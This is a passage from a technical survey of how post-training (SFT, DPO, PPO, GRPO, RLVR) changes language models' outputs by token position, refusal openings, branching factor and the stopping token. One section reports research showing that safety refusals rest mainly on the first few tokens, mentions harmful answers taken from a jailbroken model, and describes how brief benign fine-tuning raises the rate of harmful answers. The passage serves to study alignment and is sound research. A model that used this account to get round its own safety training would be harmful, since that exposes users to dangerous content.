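The difference in size between the 32-billion-parameter model and the 1.5-billion-parameter one doesn't by itself explain the rebound. Li and colleagues found that a reasoning model of the smaller size, from the same family, agreed closely with the large one from beginning to end. They did not compare the large model with its own base, however, so their numbers don't measure what training changed in that model.

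DeepSeek trained the model with SFT on reasoning text and did not apply reinforcement learning to it. If the pattern holds when the model is compared with its own base, SFT does not inherently concentrate change at the start of a response. Where SFT concentrates change may depend on the training examples, since chat answers have one characteristic opening while reasoning text has a characteristic phrase every few sentences.

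### Harmful requests

Safety-trained models refuse with stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and Google's chat model Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time. Qi and colleagues wanted to know how much of the models' safety depended on these phrases.

They prefilled the responses of *base* models with a refusal phrase. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses for three of the phrases they tried.

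| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B (base) | Gemma-7B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The chat versions, which had been through full safety training, scored 0 and 2.1 per cent with no opening supplied, so the longest phrase brought the base models roughly level with them. Qi and colleagues give a convincing explanation. In ordinary text, a writer who has just declined a request seldom goes on to fulfil it, and models already learn that pattern in pretraining. A bare apology works less well, perhaps because people also apologise before helping.

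The strict scoring makes the base models look slightly safer than they are, because a response that scored 4 counted as harmless. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a changed opening is sufficient for most refusals, though it doesn't show whether safety training changed only the opening.

Qi and colleagues compared the Llama and Gemma chat models with their base models on harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo gave to 330 instructions. For both pairs, the KL divergence between the chat model and the base model was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The researchers concluded that most of the KL divergence from safety training occurs at those first tokens.

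The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because per-token divergences add up to a total budget only on text that the tuned model itself writes. The curves do show that once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next token much as the base model does. The budget claim could still be right. Base models readily continue a refusal, so divergence may well be small late in a real refusal too. Scoring the chat models' own refusals would test this directly.

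Google trained Gemma's chat version with both SFT and RLHF, so its curve, like Llama's, shows their combined effect.

Qi and colleagues provide cleaner evidence about SFT alone, though they started with a model that had already been through chat training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless datasets, one of database queries and one of dialogue summaries. In both cases, the gradients were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. The chat model assigned very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples began directly with the content, so the model's predictions differed most from the data at the opening.

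The training also made the model less safe. After only ten steps, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5 per cent to 13.6 per cent with the database queries and 22.1 per cent with the summaries. The researchers suspect that the large early updates also disturbed the openings of refusals, which occupy the same positions. The timing fits this hypothesis, because more than 600 steps of training raised the figures only slightly further, to 14.9 and 25.5 per cent.

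### Before the first token

A language model predicts the first response token at the last token of the prompt, which in a chat is a template token. Any change that training makes to how the model opens a response must therefore take effect at or before that token.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to find what chat training had added. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces at every token to represent the text so far. A *crosscoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of two models from one shared dictionary of components. Many components correspond to a recognisable concept. A component is *chat-only* if it helps to rebuild the chat model's activations but contributes almost nothing to rebuilding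 the base model's.

Earlier crosscoders wrongly labelled many components as chat-only, and much of the paper is about a training method that largely avoids this mistake. One chat-only component found with this method responded to requests for harmful instructions, another to false statements by the user, and a third to questions about personal experience, with far more activity for "When were you scared?" than for "When are people scared?" About 40 per cent of the chat-only components were active mainly on template tokens.

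That alone doesn't show that the template tokens affect what the model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations at layer 13, in the middle of the network, into the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and those of the normal chat model on 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the responses. The divergence was more than three times as high over nine early response tokens as over full responses, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding and extends it to ordinary requests.

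They then restored the chat model's activations at only the handful of template tokens, leaving the base model's activations everywhere else. The divergence between this hybrid and the real chat model was 0.507 over the nine early tokens and 0.239 over full responses. This was as good as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific components at every token, which had cut the early divergence by half.

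The nine tokens are the second to the tenth of the response. Minder and colleagues left out the first because it would have made the template result look better than it was. The model predicts the first response token at the final template token, where this hybrid uses the chat model's activations and then the chat model's later layers, so its prediction would be almost identical to the chat model's by construction. A low divergence on the later tokens is more informative because the hybrid then uses the base model's activations at the current token and can draw on the chat model's only by attending back to the template.

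The result suggests that the model largely determines its opening before the response begins, and that later tokens continue to depend on that earlier computation. If so, "I cannot" partly reflects what the model has already computed from the request, and is also a cause of the text that follows.

The base model's unfamiliarity with template tokens may explain part of the effect. Restoring the chat model's activations would supply both the information that an assistant's turn has begun and any information about what kind of answer to give, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

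In a 300-token response, nine tokens with three times the average divergence account for 9 per cent of the total. Unless the omitted first token differs enormously, most of the difference is spread over the rest of the response. Using all the crosscoder's components removed 78 per cent of the early divergence but only 59 per cent of the divergence over full responses. Researchers therefore understand the early change better than the later change, but this does not mean the later change is small. These results come from one layer of one small model.

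### Fewer plausible continuations

Another way to see the change at the start is to count how many options a model has. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used a measure they call the *branching factor*:

$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $H_t$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution at position $t$. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and one that always had a single possible token would have a branching factor of 1.

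The branching factor, unlike KL divergence, describes a single model on text it writes itself. If it drops after tuning, the model has fewer plausible continuations, but these may not be the ones the base model preferred.

The researchers sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks from exam questions to story writing. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times that of the tuned versions. The gap was widest at the start of the response, where the branching factor could be about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a tuned one. If those values held for the first five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 plausible openings ($12^5$) and the tuned model would have two or three ($1.2^5 \approx 2.5$).

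The branching factor also tends to fall as a response goes on, in both base and tuned models. Yang and colleagues checked whether tuning was responsible by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random tokens and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again, with or without tuning. They conclude that it falls because the model conditions on what it has already written. Tuning lowers the branching factor throughout the response and makes the early fall steeper.

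Late in a response, the preceding text often leaves both the base and tuned models nearly certain of the next token, so they have less room to disagree. Divergence could therefore fall along the response even if tuning had changed the model's preferences equally at every position. Comparing early and late positions where the base model is equally uncertain would distinguish this effect from a larger change in preferences at the start, but none of the position curves described here makes that comparison.

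Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes this work, proposes a sampling schedule for reinforcement learning based on the narrowing. The schedule makes the first tokens more random and later ones less so, because exploration is most useful while many continuations are still open.

### Nudging a base model

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that tuning narrows the options so sharply because base models already contain narrow, predictable paths, and tuning steers the model onto one of them with a few stylistic words such as "Sure".

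One test used an existing technique called nudging. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but whenever its most probable token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word before the base model continued. Most of these interventions came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor fell quickly towards the range typical of tuned models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it fell more slowly but still substantially. The smaller model is very unlikely to have contributed better knowledge, so the effect probably came from the words themselves.

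The early timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure intervenes when the base model is uncertain, and base models are most uncertain at the start. Early interventions are therefore partly built into the rule. The experiment also doesn't show that assistant-style words are special. The random-token test rules out the idea that any inserted text will narrow the options, but the first words of an encyclopedia article or a news report might narrow them just as well. A low branching factor also doesn't guarantee that the base model will give a good answer, or the same answer as a tuned model.

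Nudging and the refusal-phrase experiment still support each other. In both, a few words at the start of the response moved a base model much closer to tuned behaviour, on one measure of safety in the refusal-phrase experiment and one measure of predictability in Nudging.

### Which stage narrows the options

Most developers release only a base model and a finished chat model. Yang and colleagues found two exceptions with checkpoints from the intermediate stages, and measured each checkpoint's branching factor on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter version of one of these, OLMo 2, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for SFT.

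The other, a pipeline from the open-source projects RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, includes PPO as well:

| Checkpoint | Branching factor |
|---|---|
| Base model | 4.05 |
| After SFT | 2.35 |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.17 |
| After SFT and PPO | 2.17 |

Here SFT caused most of the narrowing, and DPO and PPO each added a small, nearly identical amount. A variant that repeats DPO on fresh responses from the updated model kept more of the variety. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fresh responses explain this, and they class both DPO and PPO as offline methods. But PPO also trains on newly sampled responses, so their explanation doesn't fit their PPO result well.

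This is the closest available thing to a comparison of SFT, DPO and PPO on one measure, but it should be read cautiously because the task has only 11 story prompts and the stage that matters more differs between the two OLMo models.

The figures are also averages over whole responses, so they don't show where in a response a model has more or less choice. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of two steps. Another chooses among four equally likely tokens at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2. DPO and PPO could therefore be narrowing quite different parts of the response despite their equal scores.

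## Change in the decision to stop

Preference training often makes responses longer, but the extra length can come from changed content as well as a lower stopping probability. The best evidence on the decision to stop therefore comes from researchers who measured the stopping probability or trained it directly.

### How supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to stop

Every SFT example ends with the stopping token, and training on that token makes stopping more likely in similar contexts. Training on any other token makes stopping slightly less likely, because the probabilities at each position add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the stopping token probability $p$ at some position. If the example ends there, a training step raises the stopping token's score (the number from which the model computes the token's probability) in proportion to $1-p$. If the example continues, the step lowers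 the score in proportion to $p$.

In mid-sentence $p$ is so small that the downward push hardly matters. It matters where a response could plausibly end, such as after a paragraph. Suppose an example has $n$ paragraphs and the model gives the same $p$ at the end of each. The last paragraph pushes the score up by $1-p$ and the other $n-1$ push it down by $p$ each, for a total of

$$(1-p) - (n-1)\,p = 1 - np$$

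The pushes balance when $p = 1/n$. If trained on four-paragraph answers, this simplified model would learn to stop with probability 0.25 after each paragraph, so its answers would average four paragraphs. A real model can also use the content to estimate whether an answer is complete, so it would rarely stop after the first paragraph and usually stop after the fourth. In both cases, SFT trains the model to match the lengths of its examples.

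If a developer masks the stopping token, the upward push disappears and $-(n-1)p$ remains. Fine-tuning on answers of several paragraphs then makes the model less and less likely to stop, and its responses run on to the length limit. This can happen by accident, because developers pad the shorter responses in a batch with a filler token and mask the filler. If the filler is the stopping token, masking every copy of it also masks the real one at the end of each response.

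Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *TD-DPO* that SFT shortened a model's responses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through chat training, on Chinese dialogues between therapists and autistic children. Therapists speak briefly in such sessions. On their test prompts, average response length fell from 26.8 tokens to 9.5, and the share of responses with at least 30 tokens fell from 33 per cent to 2.2 per cent.

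The stopping token may also affect how a model tracks position. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, describe a 2020 experiment by Newman and colleagues on an artificial language of nested brackets. A model trained without the stopping token could handle sequences up to ten times longer than any in its training data. Newman and colleagues' explanation was that the stopping token leads a model to implicitly track sequence length.

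### A stopping rule written by hand

Base models can follow instructions with the help of a few handwritten rules and no fine-tuning, according to *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024). The rules form a tiny language model, whose scores the researchers combine with the base model's. One rule raises the score of the stopping token over a range of 250 tokens. Another penalises words that the response has already used. A third group of rules changes the scores of particular words by a fixed amount throughout the response, such as −5 for "I" and "What" and −6 for "should". If these scores are added to the base model's, −5 divides a word's odds by about 150.

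The stopping rule depends on the length of the text, not on what the user asked or whether the answer is complete. Such a crude rule can work if the base model already gives the stopping token a higher probability at plausible endings. Suppose that probability is 0.0001 in mid-sentence and 0.05 at the end of a complete answer. Multiplying the odds by 20 raises these probabilities to about 0.002 and 0.51. The combined model would stop about half the time when the answer is complete and almost never in the middle of a sentence.

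On this account, a base model's probability of stopping is too low overall, but it already rises in roughly the right places. Post-training could change the overall level or where the probability rises, and the DPO measurements below suggest that it changes both.

### DPO lowers the probability of stopping

Liu and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of the stopping token under DPO. They trained two SFT models of seven billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other (Tülu 2) on Llama 2. The training data came from UltraFeedback, which contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by various language models and scored by GPT-4. In each pair, the preferred response was the highest-scoring one, and the rejected response was a random choice from the other three.

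The researchers varied $\beta$, which sets how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its reference model. They evaluated each trained model on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers with its own, and corrected the scores for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
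| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The stopping token lost more probability in the Mistral models, measured by average log-ratio, than any other token that appeared at least 100 times. As $\beta$ decreased, this loss grew and outputs generally became longer. The best-scoring Mistral model, with $\beta$ at 0.01, wrote answers 75 per cent longer than the SFT model's.

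These log-ratios measure the change only at the ends of the dataset's responses, where another model had stopped. DPO made the model less likely to produce the stopping token there. The longer outputs suggest a similar change at other possible endings, such as earlier paragraph breaks, but the log-ratios don't measure it.

Liu and colleagues see this as a weakness of the KL constraint, which applies to whole responses and doesn't prevent extreme changes in single tokens. The stopping token is especially easy to change under this constraint, because a small divergence can double the length of responses, as in the earlier worked example.

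### The level and the gap

A lower stopping probability could be an improvement if it applied mainly to poor or incomplete answers. Liu and colleagues therefore used the validation pairs to measure both the average log-probability of the stopping token, here called its *level*, and the *gap* between its log-probability after preferred responses and after rejected ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SFT model gives the stopping token a probability of 0.6 after both kinds of response. Training turns it into either model A or model B:

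| | After preferred | After rejected | Average log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.50 | 1.61 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.03 | −3.25 | 0.51 |

Model A has mostly learned to keep writing after a bad answer, while Model B has learned to do so after nearly any answer and will write far too much.

The actual comparison was between DPO and a similar objective that has no reference model and uses only the response's log-probability as the reward. DPO behaved more like model A, with a larger gap and a less extreme level. The reference-free objective behaved more like model B. At its best setting, it produced answers about 3.6 times as long as the SFT model's and scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.25 for DPO. DPO lowers the stopping probability, but its reference model seems to limit the drop. The level and gap figures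 are averages over several values of $\beta$ and cover only one family of models.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of two responses, so lowering it directly favors a larger gap but doesn't directly control their overall level. If the stopping token's log-probability fell by the same amount after both responses in a pair, the loss would not change. The level of that log-probability therefore depends on side effects of training, including the lengths of the responses.

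### A second measurement, from short dialogues

Lai and colleagues also found a lower stopping probability after DPO, which they used to stop the model from agreeing with a child's mistakes or following the child off topic. They built 912 training pairs by having GPT-4.1 edit one response as little as possible to make a better or worse version. The preferred responses averaged 16.3 Chinese characters and the rejected ones 12.8.

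Lai and colleagues gave each model a dialogue with a complete reference response and recorded the probability of the stopping token at the end of the response. This probability was substantially lower for the DPO model than for the SFT model. They then had each model continue for 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable token, and recorded the stopping probability after each one. The DPO model's median stopping probability was lower than the SFT model's after all 16 tokens.

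In more of the DPO cases, the stopping probability never rose above 0.3 in the 16-token continuation. This makes it less likely that the low probability right after the reference response only meant that the DPO model would have added one more short sentence. The model's own responses also averaged 17.8 tokens, up from 9.5 after SFT, and were more repetitive. In one, it corrected a child who had said that excavators have wings, then repeatedly asked what type of machine it was.

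The test covers only 182 short clinical exchanges in one language, and it measures stopping only in models from a single family. Its result still agrees with Liu and colleagues' result, which came from very different data.

Lai and colleagues also changed how much DPO learns from different tokens. They divided each response into parts shared with its counterpart and parts that differ, then gave the two kinds of token different weights. Their preferred method, TD-DPO, does this only in the rejected response. The variants had very different effects on length:

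| Method | Weight on shared tokens, preferred response | Weight on shared tokens, rejected response | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 17.76 |
| Reweighting the preferred response only | 0.5 | 1 | 17.16 |
| Reweighting both responses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.00 |
| Masking shared tokens in both | 0 | 0 | 9.32 |
| TD-DPO | 1 | 0.5 | 7.75 |

The researchers argue that ordinary DPO disturbs shared tokens that were already fine. The stopping token may explain part of the pattern, because it ends both responses in every pair. If TD-DPO treats this token as shared, the method encourages stopping after the preferred response twice as strongly as it discourages stopping after the rejected one. With shared tokens masked, the stopping token would receive no direct signal, and the average length in that variant is 9.3 tokens, close to the SFT model's 9.5. The variants also differ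 in how they weight the edited tokens, so the table doesn't prove this explanation.

### How longer preferred responses discourage stopping

The pushes that teach an SFT model to stop can also explain why DPO makes it stop less. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response, which has $n_w$ paragraphs, and lowers that of the rejected one, which has $n_l$. If the model again stops with the same probability $p$ after every paragraph, the preferred response pushes the stopping token's score by $1 - n_w p$ and the rejected response pushes it by $-(1 - n_l p)$. The total, leaving out a common factor, is

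$$(1 - n_w p) - (1 - n_l p) = -(n_w - n_l)\,p$$

The two final stopping tokens cancel, so the total depends only on the paragraph ends where the responses continued. With $p = 0.6$, a four-paragraph preferred response and a two-paragraph rejected one give a total of −1.2, so the model becomes less likely to stop. Swapping the lengths gives +1.2, and two responses of equal length give zero.

Training on a dataset whose preferred responses are longer on average will therefore lower the stopping probability, even if raters judged only content and the better answers happened to be longer. The effect weakens as $p$ falls but never reverses. A real model can learn different stopping probabilities for different contexts, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

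Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different explanation. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probability of each whole response, and find that the ratio of the two derivatives is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

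A longer response usually has a much lower probability, because that probability is the product of more token probabilities, each below 1. If the preferred response is longer, the loss is therefore far more sensitive to its probability than to the rejected response's. They conclude that DPO concentrates on raising the probability of long preferred responses.

The formula for the derivative ratio is correct, but training changes the model's parameters and doesn't adjust response probabilities directly. A given parameter change moves a small probability by a proportionally smaller amount, which exactly cancels the ratio. DPO's gradient with respect to the parameters therefore gives the log-probabilities of both responses the same weight. Length still matters because longer responses contribute more tokens and because of the paragraph ends counted above, but the derivative ratio isn't evidence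 of this.

### Discounting the extra length

LD-DPO, the remedy Liu, Bai and colleagues propose, doesn't depend on that derivation. If two responses have 100 and 300 tokens, it counts the first 100 tokens of each in full and multiplies the log-probabilities of the longer response's remaining 200 by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\alpha = 0$ the extra tokens have no effect.

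The researchers trained three families of models on UltraFeedback, starting both from SFT models they had trained themselves ("base" in the table) and from the developers' own chat models. These are the average response lengths on AlpacaEval 2, in tokens:

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 208 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 449 |
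| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 326 | 393 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 155 |
| Qwen2 7B, chat | 373 | 437 | 356 |

DPO lengthened the responses in all six cases, and LD-DPO left them slightly shorter than before preference training. LD-DPO also scored better than DPO after correction for length. But on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, DPO shortened the Qwen2 chat model's responses from 359 tokens to 321.

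For the Llama 3 chat model, the researchers also applied the discount to only one side of each pair. Discounting only long preferred responses cut average response length by 41 tokens relative to DPO, discounting only long rejected ones cut it by 42, and doing both cut it by 85, so the two sides contributed about equally. The best value of $\alpha$ for this model was 0.5, so ignoring the extra text altogether also discarded useful information.

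These results show that length differences within pairs make DPO's responses longer. They don't show that the stopping token is responsible, because LD-DPO discounts everything beyond the shorter response's length, including the longer response's stopping token. LD-DPO may work partly by making the model less likely to start long lists or detailed sections.

### Acting on the stopping token directly

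Some preference methods, of which SimPO is the best known, divide each response's log-probability by its length so that a long response doesn't score lower merely because it has more tokens. Training with these methods lowers the average log-probability of rejected responses. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that a model can achieve this by cutting such responses short, without learning what is wrong with them, because models tend to be less certain per token about short texts than about long ones.

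They support the premise with a plot of UltraFeedback responses, in which the average uncertainty per token falls as length increases. But the plot compares different responses, so it doesn't establish that cutting a given response short would raise its average uncertainty. If the shortcut exists, it doesn't seem to dominate in practice. In Liu, Bai and colleagues' experiments, SimPO's responses on AlpacaEval 2 were shorter than DPO's for all six starting models, but still longer than those from before preference training.

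REFA's penalties are useful evidence whether or not the shortcut is common, because they act on the stopping probability itself. Gupta and colleagues tried three:

- The first is $\lambda\, P(\text{EOS at } |y|) \cdot \max(0, L - |y|)$, where $L$ is the length of the longest response to the same prompt and $\lambda$ sets the strength. It discourages stopping at the end of every shorter response, in proportion to how much shorter it is. The average output grew longer as $\lambda$ increased.
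- The second, $-\lambda \log P(\text{EOS at } |y|)$, rewards a higher stopping probability at the end of every response, as SFT does. The average output grew shorter as $\lambda$ increased.
- The third sets a budget of $b$ tokens. It penalises the average stopping probability before the budget and rewards it afterwards. As $\lambda$ increased, the average length moved towards the budget.

Each penalty moved length in the intended direction while the rest of the training objective stayed the same. Because each penalty depends only on the stopping token, this is stronger evidence than LD-DPO's that the stopping probability controls length. Win rates peaked at a moderate $\lambda$ and fell when the penalty was stronger, so length and quality are partly separate. A disadvantage of the first penalty is that it applies to preferred responses as well as rejected ones, so it discourages stopping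 after a good, concise answer whenever a longer one exists.

### Stopping under PPO and GRPO

PPO treats the stopping token as an action with its own advantage. Suppose a model stops after the second paragraph of a response with probability 0.6. The reward model would give the response 0.5 if it ended there and 0.7 on average if it continued. An accurate value model would predict $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.58$. Stopping then has an advantage of −0.08 and continuing has +0.12, so PPO lowers the stopping probability.

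PPO therefore makes responses longer if its reward model tends to score longer ones higher, whether or not the extra text is useful. Gupta and colleagues describe this preference for length as a known problem in reward models, as do Liu, Bai and colleagues.

The penalty for unfinished responses instead favours stopping. Suppose continuing carries a 5 per cent risk of hitting the length limit, and the penalty is −10, the value Ivison and colleagues used. The average reward for continuing drops from 0.7 to $0.95 \times 0.7 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.165$. Stopping now has a positive advantage of about 0.13, so even a small risk of truncation can reverse the training signal. The same PPO run could therefore make short responses longer while teaching the model to finish well before the limit.

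This reasoning gives the direction of the signal but not the size of the change. The direct measurements described above all come from DPO and related methods. To find the effect of PPO, researchers would need to compare stopping probabilities on the same text before and after PPO. Yang and colleagues found nearly equal branching factors after DPO and PPO, but branching factor is a poor measure of changes in stopping, because such a change can double response length while barely altering the average entropy per token.

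GRPO can introduce a length bias even when the reward doesn't depend on length. The original version divides each token's advantage by the length of the response. With an advantage of −1, each token in a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore lowers the probability of the short wrong answer's stopping token ten times as strongly. For correct answers, the advantage is positive, so training raises the probability of the short answer's stopping token ten times as strongly. The likely result is that wrong answers grow longer and correct ones do not. Versions of GRPO that weight all tokens equally avoid this particular bias.

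A change in stopping may also contribute to the late rise in divergence that the Qwen Pilot Team saw under RLVR.

### Training only the stopping token

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva isolated the stopping token more completely than any of these methods, though in image captioning models. SFT had taught their three models to write captions of about ten words. They had each model caption an image, then trained it to assign a lower probability to the stopping token at the end of that caption. The loss included no other token, and they used no reward model or examples of longer captions.

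For comparison, the researchers left the original models untrained and blocked the stopping token while they generated text. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the captions from 1 to 5. These are the results on one of the test sets:

| Model | Length: original | Length: blocked | Length: trained | Coherence: original | Coherence: blocked | Coherence: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with OPT | 9.6 | 35.8 | 28.7 | 3.12 | 2.05 | 2.87 |
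| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | 9.6 | 30.4 | 34.1 | 3.13 | 1.33 | 3.27 |
| PaliGemma | 10.1 | 32.8 | 21.1 | 3.59 | 1.89 | 3.25 |

Training the models and blocking the stopping token both made captions two to four times as long, but only the trained models' captions stayed reasonably coherent. With the stopping token blocked, the models typically finished their usual caption and then started another. For a photograph of two children hugging, PaliGemma added a second description, in capital letters, of the same scene.

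The trained models worked new details into the caption itself. The original FlanT5 model described a boy and girl hugging in front of trees. After training, it first placed them in front of Christmas trees at the side of a road, then mentioned the hug, and ended with the lit houses behind them. The extra detail was often relevant. On the COCO image set, this model's captions mentioned 60.8 per cent of the objects in the reference captions, up from 43.8 per cent. Its score for objects that the references didn't mention also rose, from 2.4 to 7.3, although some of those objects may have been in the pictures.

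The experiment shows that a training signal confined to the last token can change a text from its first few words onwards. The stopping token may therefore be the cause when content changes after preference training. The blocked models show that preventing a model from stopping isn't enough to produce a good longer text.

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva suggest that lowering the stopping token's probability suppresses a class of captions that tend to end early. The experiment allows a simpler explanation, because they froze the language model and trained only the component that passes image information to it. Training could therefore make stopping less likely only by changing that information, which the language model uses for every word. Preference training usually updates the language model itself, which could learn to lower the stopping probability with less effect on the preceding words.

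Captioning differs from chat in other ways that limit the comparison. Pictures nearly always contain more detail than ten words can cover, so a captioning model that can't stop can still add true details. A chat model that has already answered a factual question may only be able to repeat itself, as in the excavator dialogue. DPO also discourages stopping after some responses and encourages it after others, whereas the captioning method only discourages it. Even so, the FlanT5 model's stopping probability fell, rose substantially and then fell again during training, and the researchers had no simple explanation for this.

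## Change at scattered tokens throughout the response

Training could mainly change a few decisions, such as which method to try or whether to check a calculation, wherever they arise in the response. A graph of average change by position would then only show where such decisions are most common.

The evidence for this view is strongest for models trained with reinforcement learning to solve math problems. There is less evidence for DPO, and it is less direct.

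### Sparse change after reinforcement learning

*Sparse but Critical* compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR models trained from it. One, called SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets the probability of a token with a positive advantage rise by 28 per cent, instead of the usual 20, before clipping applies.

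The main test was AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, with 32 sampled responses per problem. On the 2024 problems, the base model's accuracy was 8.2 per cent, SimpleRL's was 25.5 and DAPO's was 44.8. Yet the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and DAPO models' next-token distributions was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions in the DAPO model's responses. For SimpleRL the figure was more than 98 per cent.

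Sparse change doesn't require a penalty for moving away from the base model, since it also occurs with DAPO, which has no such penalty. The clipping limit does affect the pattern of change. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with DAPO twice on the same data, the run with the stricter limit changed fewer positions, but its largest changes were larger than those in the other run.

Some of the zeros come from how the team measured divergence. They sampled responses with top-$p$ at 0.7 and used the same shortened distributions in the main comparison. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.72 and the tuned model gives it 0.99, both shortened distributions contain only that token, so their divergence is zero. On the full distributions it would be about 0.09. Shortening can also exaggerate small changes. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.69 to 0.71, and the base model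 gives its second choice 0.20. The base model's shortened distribution then has two tokens and the tuned model's has one, so the divergence is about 0.085. The team found the same sparsity when they repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions, so the shortening doesn't undermine the main result.

Average divergence was still highest near the start of the response. As described earlier, it had a smaller rise late in the response and varied widely between responses. The Qwen Pilot Team attribute the early peak to the choice of approach and the late rise to answer formatting and the decision to stop. The same pattern appeared in Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3-8B, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

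As with Lin and colleagues' results, most of the changes could still come later despite the early peak. If 15 per cent of the positions in a 3,000-token DAPO response changed, at most 30 of those 450 changes could be in the first 30 tokens. But 2 per cent of a 1,000-token SimpleRL response is only 20 positions, which could in principle all be in the opening. When a method changes fewer positions, it is harder to tell from the count alone whether the changes are concentrated in the opening or scattered.

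### What changes at those tokens

At positions with a divergence above 0.1, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. At about 30 per cent of these positions, the RLVR model and the base model had the same top-ranked token, and only the probabilities differed. The new top-ranked token had been among the base model's top three in more than 80 per cent of cases under DAPO and more than 90 per cent under SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5 per cent of the new top-ranked tokens had a base probability below 0.01.

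Most of these positions would count as unshifted or marginal under Lin and colleagues' rank categories, even though their probabilities changed substantially. This helps explain how GRPO could improve a model's reasoning even though *The Imitation Game* classed only 0.2 per cent of positions as shifted.

The tokens at high-divergence positions included common function words, terms used in reasoning and some fragments of equations. Those at low-divergence positions were mostly numerals and operators. For example, once the next step is to multiply 12 by 7, both versions of the model write the calculation the same way.

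SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where the base model was unsure of the next token, while DAPO also changed some confident predictions. Checking only the positions where the base model is uncertain would miss those changes.

The team also followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through DAPO training by evaluating successive checkpoints on the final model's responses. Divergence grew throughout training, fastest at the positions where it was already largest. The set of strongly changed positions came to resemble the final set only gradually, with a sharp increase in overlap near the end.

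### Denser change after supervised fine-tuning

To test whether fine-tuning in general produces sparse change, the team also trained Qwen2.5-32B with SFT for five epochs (passes through the data) on 42,000 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They measured divergence from the base model as they had for DAPO.

SFT changed many more positions. Divergence was again highest near the start but was raised across the whole response. At strongly changed positions, SFT more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three, including some to which the base model had assigned very low probability.

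*The Imitation Game* found the same contrast between SFT and GRPO in its token ranks, so two separate comparisons show that SFT changes more tokens than RLVR.

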